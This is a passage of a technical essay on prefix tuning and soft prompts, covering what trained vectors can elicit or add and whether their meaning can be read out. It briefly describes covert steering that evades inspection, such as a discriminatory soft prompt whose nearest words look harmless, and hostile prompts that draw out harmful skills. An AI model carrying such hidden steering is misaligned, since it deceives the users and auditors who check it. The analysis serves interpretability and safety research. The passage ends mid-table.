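We can check this by multiplying the table by $a$. Since $a^\top a$ equals $\lVert a \rVert^2$, it cancels the denominator and leaves $W(a'-a)$, the missing difference. The table has rank 1, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. It does not change the effect of $W$ on any vector at right angles to $a$.

Every quantity in the worked example is a single number, so if $W$ is 1, the formula reduces to $(a'-a)/a$. Replacing the prefix with a weight change requires lowering the weight by 0.125 where the prefix turns 8 into 7, raising it by 0.25 where 4 becomes 5, and lowering it by 0.05 where 8 becomes 7.6. The same prefix corresponds to three different weight changes because $a$ and $a'$ both depend on the query and the surrounding text.

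This simple formula ignores skip connections, which carry a vector around each part of a layer and add it back afterwards. The full theorem handles them by also changing a bias (a vector of weights that a layer adds to its result), and it extends to many layers. Dherin and colleagues tested it on a ten-layer network trained on small regression problems. The network with the context and the patched network without it differed by about one millionth.

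Most large language models have no such bias. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, found a version that works without it, using two rank-1 changes and a rescaling of the layer's output. They tested it on Google's Gemma 3 with a prompt that asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. Without the prompt, the patched model gave almost exactly the same probabilities as the original model with the prompt, and it chose the same tokens.

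The experiment by Goldwaser and colleagues needed a new set of weights for every token of the forecast. To compute each set, they first ran the original model on the full prompt and recorded the results that the patched model had to reproduce. Because the weight changes can't be calculated without this step, they describe the prompt's effect but can't replace the prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a prompt is a temporary piece of fine-tuning.

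Infinitely many other weight changes would also give the same output, and in theory the last layer alone could absorb the whole context, so the result can't show where in the network a goal is located. Dherin and colleagues proved that applying their updates would give the same output as processing the context, but they call the updates implicit because no computer running the model performs them.

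The theorem is also too general to settle anything about trained vectors in particular. It holds for any context and any weights, including the random weights a network has before training, and even if a different mechanism replaces attention. The question about lentils corresponds to a weight change just as the energy-saving vectors do. If that were enough to make something a disposition, every message typed to a chatbot would give it a new disposition that lasts for one token.

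A single change that worked for every query would be much more useful, because an engineer could make it once and delete the prefix. Dherin and colleagues say that the dependence on the query suggests that no such change exists for transformers in general. This dependence isn't proof, because a larger change might work for every query even though the smallest one differs from query to query. The worked example rules this out when the later weights receive only the output of a single head, since they would have to treat the same 8 in two different ways. In a real network, later layers also receive the original token and the output of many other heads, so they have more information for telling the queries apart. Engineers can find fixed changes that approximate a prompt.

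For one kind of network an exact conversion does exist. In linear attention, the raw weight is simply the product $q \cdot k$, and nothing divides by the total. A prefix then adds

$$\sum_i (q \cdot k_i)\, p_i = \Big(\sum_i p_i k_i^\top\Big) q$$

to the output. The table in brackets is the same for every query and every text, so here the prefix really is a fixed set of weights that the query passes through. *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (2024) works out this conversion for a wider family of networks, including ones that do divide by a total. The conversion requires new bias terms, because the attempt to do it by changing existing weights failed. It depends on taking the query outside the sum, as in the formula above. Ordinary attention puts the product $q \cdot k_i$ inside an exponential, so the query can't be separated from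 the keys in this way.

### What can be folded into the weights

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) addresses this question in its classification of 382 ways of adapting a model. It calls a method mergeable if some setting of the original network's weights computes the same function as the adapted network. LoRA is mergeable because the product of its trained matrices can be added directly to a weight matrix in the original network.

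A prefix does not pass, at least within a single attention head. The proof uses a text of one token, which gets all the attention because there is nothing else to attend to. In a head without biases, doubling that token's vector then doubles the output, whatever the head's weights are.

A prefix breaks this rule. Suppose the token's vector is a single number, its value is three times that number, and its raw weight is always 1. Inputs of 1 and 2 then give outputs of 3 and 6. Adding a prefix with value 0, whose raw weight is 2 when the input is 1 and 4 when the input is 2, changes the outputs to 3/3 = 1 and 6/5 = 1.2. Doubling the input no longer doubles the output, so no choice of the head's own weights can reproduce the prefix's effect.

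The theorem covers generic prefixes, meaning all but a few special cases, in any head whose query and output tables are not zero. It does not cover the other layers, so changing weights across the whole network might still reproduce the prefix's effect. Li and colleagues list this as an open problem.

They also point out that an engineer can set a LoRA or an adapter to zero, so that the adapted model begins training identical to the original. A prefix in a working head has no such setting, because an exponential is never zero and the prefix always takes some attention. In the worked example, a prefix with value 6 leaves the output unchanged only when the output was already 6.

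Mergeability is a doubtful test of whether something is an input or part of the network, because it would make ordinary adapters inputs. The test counts LoRA as part of the network because it folds into the weights, and a prefix as an input because it stays outside. But adapters can't fold into the neighbouring weights either, because they have a nonlinear function in the middle, and Li and colleagues put them in the same class as prefixes. Yet Lester and colleagues use adapters as their example of something that does change the network's function.

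The result also depends on details of the design. PyTorch, a neural network library, has an option that gives attention one extra trained key and value, stored with the rest of the weights. As Li and colleagues note, a head with this option could hold a one-position prefix entirely in its weights. LLaMA-Adapter averages the trained positions separately from the text and adds the result through a trained gate. With one trained position, it adds the same vector every time, which a bias could supply. With two or more, the added vector varies with the query, so a fixed bias can't replace it. In linear attention, as shown above, the effect of a prefix of any length is a fixed table.

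Nobody using the energy-saving model would notice these differences in arithmetic. It would be strange if the same twenty vectors, steering the same conversations, were an instruction in a model with ordinary attention and a disposition in one with linear attention. Whether a prefix can be merged into the weights affects how much compute the model needs, but it is a poor test of whether a goal belongs to the model.

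### Moving the brackets

The identity and the theorem are both examples of what programmers call partial application, which means holding some of a function's inputs fixed and treating what remains as a new function. The output of an adapted model is a function $f(\theta, P, x)$ of the frozen weights $\theta$, the prefix $P$ and the user's text $x$. Lester and colleagues fix only $\theta$ and see the model as a function of the prefix and the text. He and colleagues also fix $P$ and see it as a function of the text alone, but the output is the same.

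Computability theory has a formal version, the s-m-n theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene. If program number $e$ takes two inputs, there is a mechanical procedure $s$ that takes $e$ and the first input and writes a new program that needs only the second:

$$\varphi_e(p, x) = \varphi_{s(e,p)}(x)$$

Here $\varphi_e(p,x)$ is the result of running program $e$ on $p$ and $x$. The procedure can simply write the value of $p$ at the top of the old program. A developer does much the same by packing the energy-saving vectors into one file with the frozen weights and calling the result a new model. Conversely, the weights are also an input in the sense that the software that runs a language model reads them from a file.

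In *HyperPELT*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2022) concluded from He and colleagues' identity that prefix vectors count approximately as weights of the model. They built a system that answers questions about pictures. A small extra network turns each picture into prefix vectors and adapter weights for a language model, whereas other systems put the picture into the input sequence alongside the words. They describe this as generating new parameters from the picture, and mention as an advantage that the picture takes up none of the space for text. A picture can therefore be treated as an input or as a source of parameters for the same kind of task.

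Someone who knows only which outputs follow from which combinations of weights, prefix and text cannot tell where the network ends and its input begins. The claim that the line between them is arbitrary is therefore partly right. That claim is the first half of an argument that the choice between instruction and disposition is meaningless.

But the same argument applies to anything that depends on two things at once, including cases where its conclusion is false. A shop's till multiplies the price of an item by a tax rate. The totals are the same whether the cashier types in the rate with every sale or the manufacturer builds it into the machine. If the government changes the tax, though, a shop whose cashiers type in the rate has to tell them the new one, while a shop with the rate built in needs a new till. The rate is in a particular place in each shop, and the regrouping shows only that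 we can't work out where from the totals.

So the differences have to come from facts about the system other than its outputs. Mergeability is one candidate, with the weaknesses already described. Another is reuse. Tasks on a server share the frozen weights but not the vectors, so "the model" could mean the shared weights and "what the model is given" could include the vectors. But a server can also keep many LoRAs separate and apply a different one to each request, and few people would call a LoRA an input for that reason. If the developer later merges one of them into the weights, it can no longer be swapped, but the model's behaviour stays the same. Reuse therefore depends on how someone chooses to store and serve the trained numbers.

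How long something stays fixed is a better criterion. The user's text changes with every message, the twenty vectors stay the same for every user until the developer trains new ones, and the frozen weights outlast many sets of vectors. By this criterion the photograph is an input, whatever anyone calls the numbers computed from it, because the next question may come with a different photograph. The rank-1 changes of Dherin and colleagues are not weights in the ordinary sense, because they last for a single token. The energy-saving vectors are much closer to weights, because training set them and they stay the same from one input to the next. Whether they are also inside the network is a matter of convention, because the computation can be regrouped.

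Timescale still doesn't separate the vectors from a written system prompt, which also stays the same for every user until the developer changes it. The difference is that a person wrote the prompt, while gradient descent produced the vectors. Timescale also doesn't give the same answer for everyone involved. For a developer who sells one frozen model as an energy adviser, a tutor and a poet, the vectors are an input, because the developer supplies different ones for each product and can remove any of them in a second. A customer who asks the energy adviser about lentils and gets an answer about gas bills can't see or remove the vectors, or tell whether the gas bills came from them or from the weights.

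## What trained vectors can elicit and what they cannot add

A researcher can learn more than the customer by training vectors for a task that the frozen model never learned. If the model then does the task, the vectors have added an ability, but if vectors work only for tasks the model could already do, they only elicit abilities. The energy-saving model probably depends on elicitation, because Llama 3 8B can already discuss gas bills and change the subject. Experiments on small networks partly support the view that vectors only elicit abilities, though in some cases a prefix fails to elicit an ability the model has.

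### What a prefix leaves unchanged

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived a limit from the arithmetic of attention. A prefix doesn't change the raw weight $w_j$ that a query gives to content position $j$. It only adds $Z_P$ to the total by which attention divides every raw weight. For any two content positions $j$ and $k$, the ratio between their shares $a_j$ and $a_k$ therefore stays the same:

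$$\frac{a_j}{a_k} = \frac{w_j/(Z_P+Z_C)}{w_k/(Z_P+Z_C)} = \frac{w_j}{w_k}$$

In the earlier example with raw weights of 3 and 1, a prefix with raw weight 4 halves the two tokens' shares, from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.375 and 0.125, but the first token still gets three times as much attention as the second. In Petrov and colleagues' example, if "tomato" attends most to "salad", no prefix in that layer can make it attend more to another word in the text. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the tables that produce the queries and keys. Soft prompts and written instructions have the same limit as prefixes, because each is equivalent to some prefix.

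Within the layer, a prefix can only pull each output towards its own values. A longer prefix could in principle pull different queries in different directions, but Petrov and colleagues found that queries divided their attention among the prefix positions in nearly the same way whatever the input. They suspect that attracting attention through a trained vector's key conflicts with setting the direction of the pull through its value. This explanation fits their set-up, where the frozen layer computes both key and value from one trained vector, better than it fits the original prefix tuning, which trains keys and values separately.

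### Sorting and counting

To test whether the limit matters, Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits into ascending order. It got the whole sequence right 91% of the time. Fine-tuning the model to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy on the new task and 0% on the old one. A one-position prefix trained for the new task scored 0% on it. The original model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that pattern as fine-tuning had.

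A second network, with one layer and four heads, learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the network picked more or less at random and scored about 25% on each. A prefix trained for one task raised its accuracy to between 90% and 98%. The heads had specialised during the original training, some attending to small digits first, some to large ones and some to each digit in turn, so no task needed a new attention pattern.

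Petrov and colleagues also examined the attention layer's output just before the network produced its first digit. Without a prefix, the outputs did not show which task the network was about to do, but with one they formed a separate cluster for each task. They think that the attention layer works on all four tasks in parallel and that the prefix's pull determines which result the next part of the network uses.

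They then trained prefixes for a deeper network on two tasks it had never seen. A ten-position prefix reached 93% on sorting the digits and adding one to each, which combines two skills the network already had. The prefix scored only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 5, 3, 1 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. Counting is not hard for a transformer, since two layers with two heads are enough to do it exactly.

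The prefix's failure at counting can't be explained by too few trained numbers, because a LoRA with exactly as many as a twelve-position prefix learned to count with 92% accuracy, while the prefix scored 0%. This LoRA changed only the part of each layer outside attention. The weights that produce queries and keys stayed frozen, as they do with a prefix, so the LoRA could alter attention only indirectly, by changing the inputs to later layers. The prefix could change those inputs too. Its failure must therefore come from how little control it has over them, and the fixed attention ratios within a layer can't fully explain it.

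### Does depth remove the limit?

Petrov and colleagues work out how a prefix in one layer affects attention in the next. Leave out everything between the two attention layers, and let $t_i$ and $t_j$ be the first layer's outputs at two content positions. A one-position prefix with value $p$ and prefix shares $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ moves both outputs towards $p$. If $H$ combines the next layer's query and key tables, the new match between the two positions is

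$$(1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j + \lambda_j(1-\lambda_i)\,t_i^\top H p + \lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\,p^\top H t_j + \lambda_i\lambda_j\,p^\top H p$$

The first term is the original match, scaled down. The third can make certain words attract more attention from every query, so a prefix in an early layer might make "gas" stand out in later layers. None of the terms contains a new rule for how a particular query should match a particular key. Fine-tuning can add such a rule by changing $H$. The derivation covers only two simplified layers, and nobody has proved how much of the restriction still holds in a network with thirty.

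*PrefixMemory-Tuning* argues that little of it does. The paper trained prefixes for Llama 2 7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, then plotted the attention over the real words after removing the prefix's share and rescaling the rest. In the final layer, this pattern had changed considerably. The paper also compared the internal representations of the original and adapted Qwen models at layer 18, using a measure that equals 1 when the two have the same structure. LoRA scored 0.998, a 32-position prefix 0.824 and a 64-position prefix 0.796.

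The plots are direct evidence, but they cover only one layer and one example from each of two datasets. The similarity scores are weaker evidence than the team suggests. The team treats a change in representations as a close approximation of a change in attention patterns, but a prefix also changes representations by mixing in its own values, even when every attention ratio stays the same. Both groups agree that a prefix can alter attention in later layers, but they disagree about why prefixes do badly in large models.

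They do badly in a test that gave each method one training example for each possible answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Training examples | Llama 2 7B, prefix | Llama 2 7B, LoRA | Qwen2.5 3B, prefix | Qwen2.5 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the emotion in a Reddit comment | 28 | 5.6 | 36.2 | 21.2 | 26.8 |
| Classify a Wikipedia abstract | 14 | 61.3 | 90.1 | 82.0 | 89.5 |
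| Answer a question about dates | 6 | 21.3 | 67.4 | 52.0 | 61.4 |

Fourteen examples can't teach a model to tell companies from athletes. If a LoRA reaches 90% after training on them, the knowledge was already in the frozen weights, and the prefix failed to bring all of it out. This counts against Petrov and colleagues' proposal to use prefixes to test which skills a model has. They reason that if training a prefix for a task fails, the model probably lacks a skill the task requires, but Llama 2 had the skill and the prefix still did poorly.

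*PrefixMemory-Tuning* attributes prefix tuning's limits to competition for attention between the prefix and the user's text. A long prefix can outweigh a short question, and a short prefix loses its influence as the text grows. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of both effects for text prompts. If a prompt is long enough compared with the answer, a given transformer produces almost the same output for all questions with the same length and last token. The prompt hardly changes the average loss if the answer is long enough compared with the prompt. These results apply as lengths grow without limit, so a developer can't use them to predict when twenty vectors would stop steering a conversation.

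*PrefixMemory-Tuning* moved the prefix out of attention, and accuracy improved a great deal. But it also replaced the prefix's handful of keys and values with a whole trained table, which is far more flexible. Because it made both changes at once, the improvement doesn't show that competition for attention was the main problem.

### One coin or two

A frozen model can have every ingredient of a task and still not do it properly with any prefix that training finds. The clearest case comes from Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each sequence came from a different coin, whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the best prediction for the next flip is then

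$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

A network trained this way behaves roughly like a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a spread of beliefs about the coin and narrows it as flips come in. A prefix acts as extra evidence before the first real flip.

The first target was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. No prefix of six ordinary tokens makes the network's predictions optimal for this coin. A prefix of one head and five tails, for example, leads to a first prediction of 2/8, or 25%. Six trained vectors made the predictions optimal because they put the network into internal states that no sequence of six flips produces.

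For the second target, each sequence came from one of two coins, with a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. The best predictor soon puts most of its weight on one coin. After six heads and four tails, the 80% coin is sixteen times as likely as the other, so the chance of another head is about 76%. The pretrained network's rule gives 7/12, or 58%. Putting three heads and three tails in front makes this worse, at 10/18, or 56%. Extra flips only concentrate the network's distribution over the chance of heads around a single value, and this task needs a distribution with two peaks.

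On the two-coin task, a soft prompt improved the predictions but never made them optimal, even with 25 vectors, while full fine-tuning and LoRA both succeeded. The mathematical argument applies only to an ideal predictor and real tokens, so for trained vectors the evidence for this limit comes from experiments with very small networks. The result still complicates the idea that prefixes work whenever the frozen model has the right parts. A prefix could get a model to sort and then add one, which combines two known skills, but it did not make predictions optimal on the two-coin task, although both coins were within the range of the original training.

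### Writing the answer into the vector

In a network designed for the purpose, a single trained vector can contain the whole behaviour. Petrov and colleagues built a one-layer transformer that can produce any sequence of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, depending only on the one vector at its start. The vector simply lists the sequence:

$$s = \left(\frac{Y_1-1}{V}, \ldots, \frac{Y_N-1}{V}\right)$$

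With a vocabulary of ten tokens, the vector for the target sequence 7, 2, 5 is (0.6, 0.1, 0.4). To produce the second token, one attention head copies the vector and another supplies a marker for the second position, (0, 1, 0). Their sum is (0.6, 1.1, 0.4). The next part of the network subtracts 1 from each number and replaces negative results with zero, which leaves (0, 0.1, 0). A final step converts 0.1 back into token 2.

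A similar design handles a user's input. The vector encodes a table with a one-token reply for each of the $V$ tokens the user might enter, and the network looks up the right one. There are $V^V$ such tables, and one trained vector can specify any of them, while one ordinary token can select from at most $V$.

Real models also respond to this extra freedom, though nobody designed them to. When Petrov and colleagues gave the 7-billion-weight LLaMA each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, it produced 24,426 different continuations. When they trained the first vector instead, they found vectors that made the model produce 46,812 different ten-token sequences, and their search was not exhaustive.

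Text prompts don't have this freedom. Yu and colleagues point out that there are fewer short prompts than long answers, so no short prompt can elicit some of those answers. They also prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer can give every possible set of answers if the length of its text prompt can grow no faster than a fixed power of the answers' length. Their proof uses two questions whose outputs become more alike as the prompt gets longer, so the network can't answer both correctly.

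Other researchers have proved that prompting is universal, meaning that some fixed network can approximate every function in a broad class if it receives the right vectors. These proofs don't settle whether the behaviour is in the weights or in the prompt. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) round inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite though enormous number of functions. Ten possible inputs and ten possible outputs allow ten billion. They number the functions and build a transformer that computes function 1 when it receives prompt 1, function 2 when it receives prompt 2, and so on. The weights of this transformer contain every function and the prompt only selects one, whereas in the lookup network of Petrov and colleagues, the vector contains the function itself.

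Wang and colleagues also found a contrary case, a single layer and a set of two examples that no soft prompt of any length can fit. Both examples end in the same token, so the final query is the same and the prefix pulls both outputs towards the same point. Suppose that, without a prefix, the outputs are 8 and 4, and the task requires 9 and 3. The prefix's own average would have to be above 9 to raise the first output and below 3 to lower the second. More vectors don't help, because they still produce only one average for that query. In their experiment with such examples, lengthening the prompt eventually stopped reducing the error, while a LoRA of width 2 brought it almost to zero.

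The proof assumes a single layer. With more layers, the shared token can pick up different information from the two texts before it forms its next query. The same paper shows that some sets of $n$ examples need at least $n$ prompt vectors in a single layer, which makes prompts an inefficient way to store unrelated facts.

The newest universality result doesn't need a specially designed network. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, start with a one-layer transformer whose weights are random numbers. It has learned nothing. They choose $n$ points $x_i$ where they know the value $y_i$ of some function, and they calculate one prompt vector for each point. The network then approximates the function at a new point $x$ by

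$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i \exp\!\big(-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2\big)\,y_i}{\sum_i \exp\!\big(-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2\big)}$$

This is a weighted average in which nearby points count for more, and $h$ sets how quickly their influence fades with distance. If the function is 10 at 0 and 20 at 1, and $h$ is 0.5, the estimate at 0.25 is about 12.7. Attention is also a weighted average, so each prompt vector needs only a key that gives the right weight and a value equal to $y_i$. Both conditions are linear equations, and with random weights they almost certainly have a solution. A further adjustment makes the query's attention to itself negligible. The construction uses no gradient descent at any stage.

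The network here is little more than a calculator, and everything specific to the task is in the prompt, so the prompt must be long. For a function without sudden jumps that depends on one quantity, using eight times as many vectors reduces the squared error to about a quarter. If the function depends on ten quantities, the same reduction takes about 4,096 times as many. The increase would be far larger for a function from conversations to replies.

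Gradient descent can also find useful vectors for untrained networks, at least in very simple tasks. Genewein and colleagues trained soft prompts for a random one-layer transformer and got close to optimal predictions for coins of unknown bias. The predictions soon got worse beyond the fifty flips used in training, and soft prompts had little effect on an untrained LSTM. In language tasks, the frozen weights matter much more. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained prefixes to test what information GPT-2 holds. When GPT-2's weights were random, the prefix did barely better than always giving the most common answer.

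### Where the goal resides

In the four-task network, the weights contain the procedures and the prefix determines which one runs. Without a prefix, the network sorts upwards only about a quarter of the time, so the frozen model has the ability but no steady tendency to use it. Since a goal was defined at the start as a tendency, the goal appears only when the prefix is there. In the lookup network, even the ability depends on the vector, because the weights contain only a way of reading the task from it.

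The energy-saving model has to be much closer to the four-task network. Its 160-kilobyte file has room for about 27,000 words of plain text, too few to hold a reply to everything a user might ask. Its grammar and its knowledge of lentils and gas cookers must come from the frozen weights. The vectors may need to supply very little, because the written instruction to bring every conversation round to saving energy is about fifteen tokens long and carries fewer than 300 bits. If that instruction works, 300 bits are enough to select the behaviour.

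However, training may store more than the minimum. Suppose every training conversation recommended an invented electricity tariff by name and price. The frozen model would contain no information about this tariff, but one vector can elicit thousands of sequences from LLaMA, which suggests that twenty vectors might well hold the tariff's name and price. The same file would then both select a general behaviour that the model could already produce and add a fact that it never had.

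The positive results from small networks probably carry over to large ones better than the negative results. A prefix that can select and combine skills in a network with four of them should have more skills to draw on in a model trained on a large part of the internet. Steering a model towards energy, flattery or brand promotion combines skills it already has. The ratio theorem is exact at any model size, but only within a layer. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their other limits apply to large pretrained models. It is also hard to find a task that is new to a large model in the way counting was new to the sorting network. Genewein and colleagues make this point about frontier models, whose training data nobody can fully describe.

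This uncertainty affects a safety argument made by Petrov and colleagues. They argue that prompts and prefixes can't steer a model towards new harmful behaviour, so when a hostile prompt succeeds, alignment training must have hidden the harmful skill without removing it. But their own prefix produced a behaviour the network had never shown, by combining two that it had. A harmful behaviour could likewise be a new combination of harmless skills. If a trained prefix makes a model behave harmfully, the frozen model probably had the skills involved, but it may have had no tendency to use them that way.

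## Whether a trained vector says anything

The written instruction in the energy-saving model has a meaning anyone can state, which is to bring the conversation round to saving energy. The twenty vectors produce much the same conversations, but that alone doesn't give them a meaning, just as a thump can change the station on an old radio without being a message.

Having an effect, carrying information and meaning something are three different properties. A vector has an effect if adding it changes the model's behavior. It carries information about a task if someone with the right decoding method could work out the task from its numbers. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall in this way, though nobody made them to be read. A vector means something to the model if the model can use it as it uses a word, by negating it, paraphrasing it, combining it with other words or discussing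 it without acting on it.

The experiments with sorting networks and coins leave no doubt that trained vectors have effects. Information and meaning need evidence of their own.

### The nearest words

A soft prompt's vectors have the same number of dimensions as the embeddings of real words, so one way to read the prompt is to replace each vector with the word whose embedding is closest. Lester and colleagues listed the five nearest words for each vector in their trained prompts. Many lists were groups of words with similar meanings, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". The words nearest to random vectors from the same space did not form such groups. In the prompts for BoolQ, where about a fifth of the questions concern nature or science, "science" and "engineering" were often among the nearest words. However, the words did not form a sentence when read in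 order, and in long prompts several vectors had the same nearest word.

Some of these word families may come from the vectors' starting points rather than from training. Lester and colleagues usually started their vectors from real words, and a vector that starts at "technology" and moves only a little will still have "technologies" next to it. Their comparison with random vectors can't rule this out. The answer words are better evidence of an effect of training, because they were among the nearest words even when the vectors had started as random numbers. Training had apparently moved the vectors towards the words the model needed to produce.

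The starting point also largely determined the nearest words in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which trained one to three vectors to help a frozen model find objects in pictures. Each vector started as the embedding of a blank space, and training hardly changed its nearest words. But when the accompanying question didn't name the object, the trained vectors were close to the model's representations of image patches that showed it. The vectors therefore contained information about the object that could not be found by listing their nearest words.

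The words nearest to a soft prompt's vectors also work poorly in its place, which suggests that they don't capture what it does. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023), a soft prompt for BERT scored 48.26% on a test of factual recall, while its nearest words scored 1.21%.

Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, require a reading of a soft prompt to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the prompt does, and scrutable, meaning that a person can understand it. They searched for text prompts that classify film reviews, with and without a reward for natural-sounding language. Without the reward, the search found "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", which gave 81% accuracy. With a small reward, it found "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which gave 71% and is hardly clearer. Both prompts consist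 of ordinary English words, so the use of vectors can't be the only cause of the obscurity. A search that mainly optimizes accuracy does little to favor readable prompts, whether they are made of words or vectors.

Huang and colleagues call their analysis of how the vectors are arranged interpretable, but it gives no hint of the task.

### Prompt Waywardness

A soft prompt's nearest words can be almost anything its maker wants, as Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed with GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million weights. They chose five classification tasks and 62 texts that had nothing to do with them. Of these texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection of text. For every combination they trained a soft prompt to do the task while staying close to the irrelevant text:

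$$\ell'(p) = \ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert p - E(t)\rVert^2}{L}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the ordinary task loss, $E(t)$ is the sequence of embeddings for the chosen text $t$, and $L$ is the number of tokens. The constant $\gamma$, usually 0.01, sets how strongly training keeps the vectors close to $E(t)$.

They hypothesize that for any task, model and prompt length, every text of that length has a soft prompt whose nearest words are exactly that text and whose loss is within a small number $\Delta$ of the best soft prompt's. The same $\Delta$ applies to every text of that length, even one that contradicts the task.

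In the experiments, soft prompts trained so that their nearest words would match a chosen text lost little accuracy. Averaged over the 62 texts, accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews fell from 92.4% to 91.9%, and accuracy at sorting news by topic fell from 88.1% to 87.3%. The largest relative loss on any task was 2.3%. On four of the five tasks, the nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by 94% or more. One soft prompt sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy while its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews while its nearest words were a line of C++ code.

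Khashabi and colleagues also trained soft prompts to stay near true descriptions of the tasks. This didn't help accuracy, which fell by an average of 1.6%, compared with 1.4% for the irrelevant texts.

They explain the result by the geometry of the embedding space. Each word's embedding is surrounded by a region of points that are closer to it than to any other word's embedding. The region contains infinitely many vectors, and a deep network can respond very differently to two of them. Larger models lost less accuracy (0.2% with 1.5 billion weights, against 1.2% with 124 million), which fits this explanation. When the text was only four tokens long, there was too little room, and the overlap fell below 60%.

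A soft prompt that classifies 92% of reviews correctly must relate to reviews, even though the words nearest to it don't. Khashabi and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that continuous prompts don't relate to the task being solved. Their soft prompts also needed an extra term in the loss to keep them near the chosen text, and some of the words that still changed suggest where training would have taken the prompts without that term. In one soft prompt for grading reviews on a five-point scale, "passive sheep" had become "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is a common label for the lowest grade. That prompt's accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 51.2% for one that matched the text exactly.

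The result makes nearest words useless as a safeguard. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The prompt discriminates against a minority, but the company reassures customers by showing them the prompt's nearest words, which are harmless. The developer of the energy-saving vectors could likewise train them so that their nearest words describe an impartial cookery assistant.

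### Getting a description out of the model

In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) had the frozen model produce the description. Their method, InSPEcT, runs the model twice. In the first run, the model processes the soft prompt, and the researchers copy its internal vectors from one layer. In the second run, the model processes a list of task descriptions that ends in a row of placeholder tokens. The researchers overwrite the placeholders' internal vectors with the copied ones and let the model continue. If the model processes the soft prompt as something like a task description, it should continue the list with a description of that task.

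They trained twelve soft prompts for each of five classification tasks, with 7 to 56 vectors in each prompt, and tested the method on two Llama models. The best descriptions contained every correct label and scored 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1 for overlap with reference descriptions. One description of a news-sorting prompt was "Sports? Technology? Business? World?", which names all four topics. The descriptions improved as the soft prompts became more accurate. If the model had only been guessing common tasks, its descriptions would have been as good for bad soft prompts as for good ones.

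Ramati and colleagues also used InSPEcT to look for shortcuts in soft prompts trained on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. In SNLI, certain words go with certain answers by accident. "Outside", for instance, tends to appear when the second sentence does follow. When such a word appeared in a soft prompt's description, the model's answers were usually biased towards the matching label, but when none appeared there was no such bias on average. The descriptions therefore reflected something about how the soft prompts worked as well as what the task was.

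InSPEcT often fails. Ramati and colleagues left one of the five tasks, TREC, out of their results because the accuracy and the descriptions were poor. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) found that the method depends heavily on which layer the researcher copies from and which layer receives the copy. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 such pairs, and most produce nonsense. When they chose the best pair on one set of classification tasks and applied it to new ones, the descriptions contained none of the correct labels.

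Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a translator, using LoRA to teach a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to turn soft prompts into written task descriptions. On new classification tasks, it named 80% of the labels. They trained a second translator on 539 more varied tasks and used its descriptions as prompts. The outputs scored 0.22 for overlap with the correct answers, about 32% of the soft prompts' score. InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13%.

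The 32% figure makes the translations look worse than they are. Even instructions written by people scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, so most of the shortfall arises because this model does much better with trained vectors than with any text. But some translations were fluent and wrong, such as one that described a film-review task as sorting messages into invitations and calls to retweet.

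A translator shows that the information is in the numbers, but not that the frozen model understands them, because the translator is a separate network trained for the purpose. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that a similar method might one day describe a LoRA in words. If it did, a change to the weights would carry information about its task in the same sense as a soft prompt does. So carrying information can't be what makes something an instruction.

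### New words in a frozen model

Neologism learning, introduced in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), provides better evidence about meaning. The researcher adds one new word to a frozen model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding. Unlike an ordinary soft prompt, the vector is used as a word in a sentence, such as "Give me a ___ answer". If nobody uses the word, the model's output is unchanged.

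In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven kinds of answer in Google's Gemma 3 4B. They asked Gemma for synonyms of each word and asked it twelve open questions about the word's meaning. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies to those questions into one long description. To test each synonym or description, the team used it in place of the trained word. The percentages below show how much of the distance from Gemma's usual answers to the training examples each wording covered.

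| Trained behaviour | Starting word | Some of the synonyms Gemma gave | Trained word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
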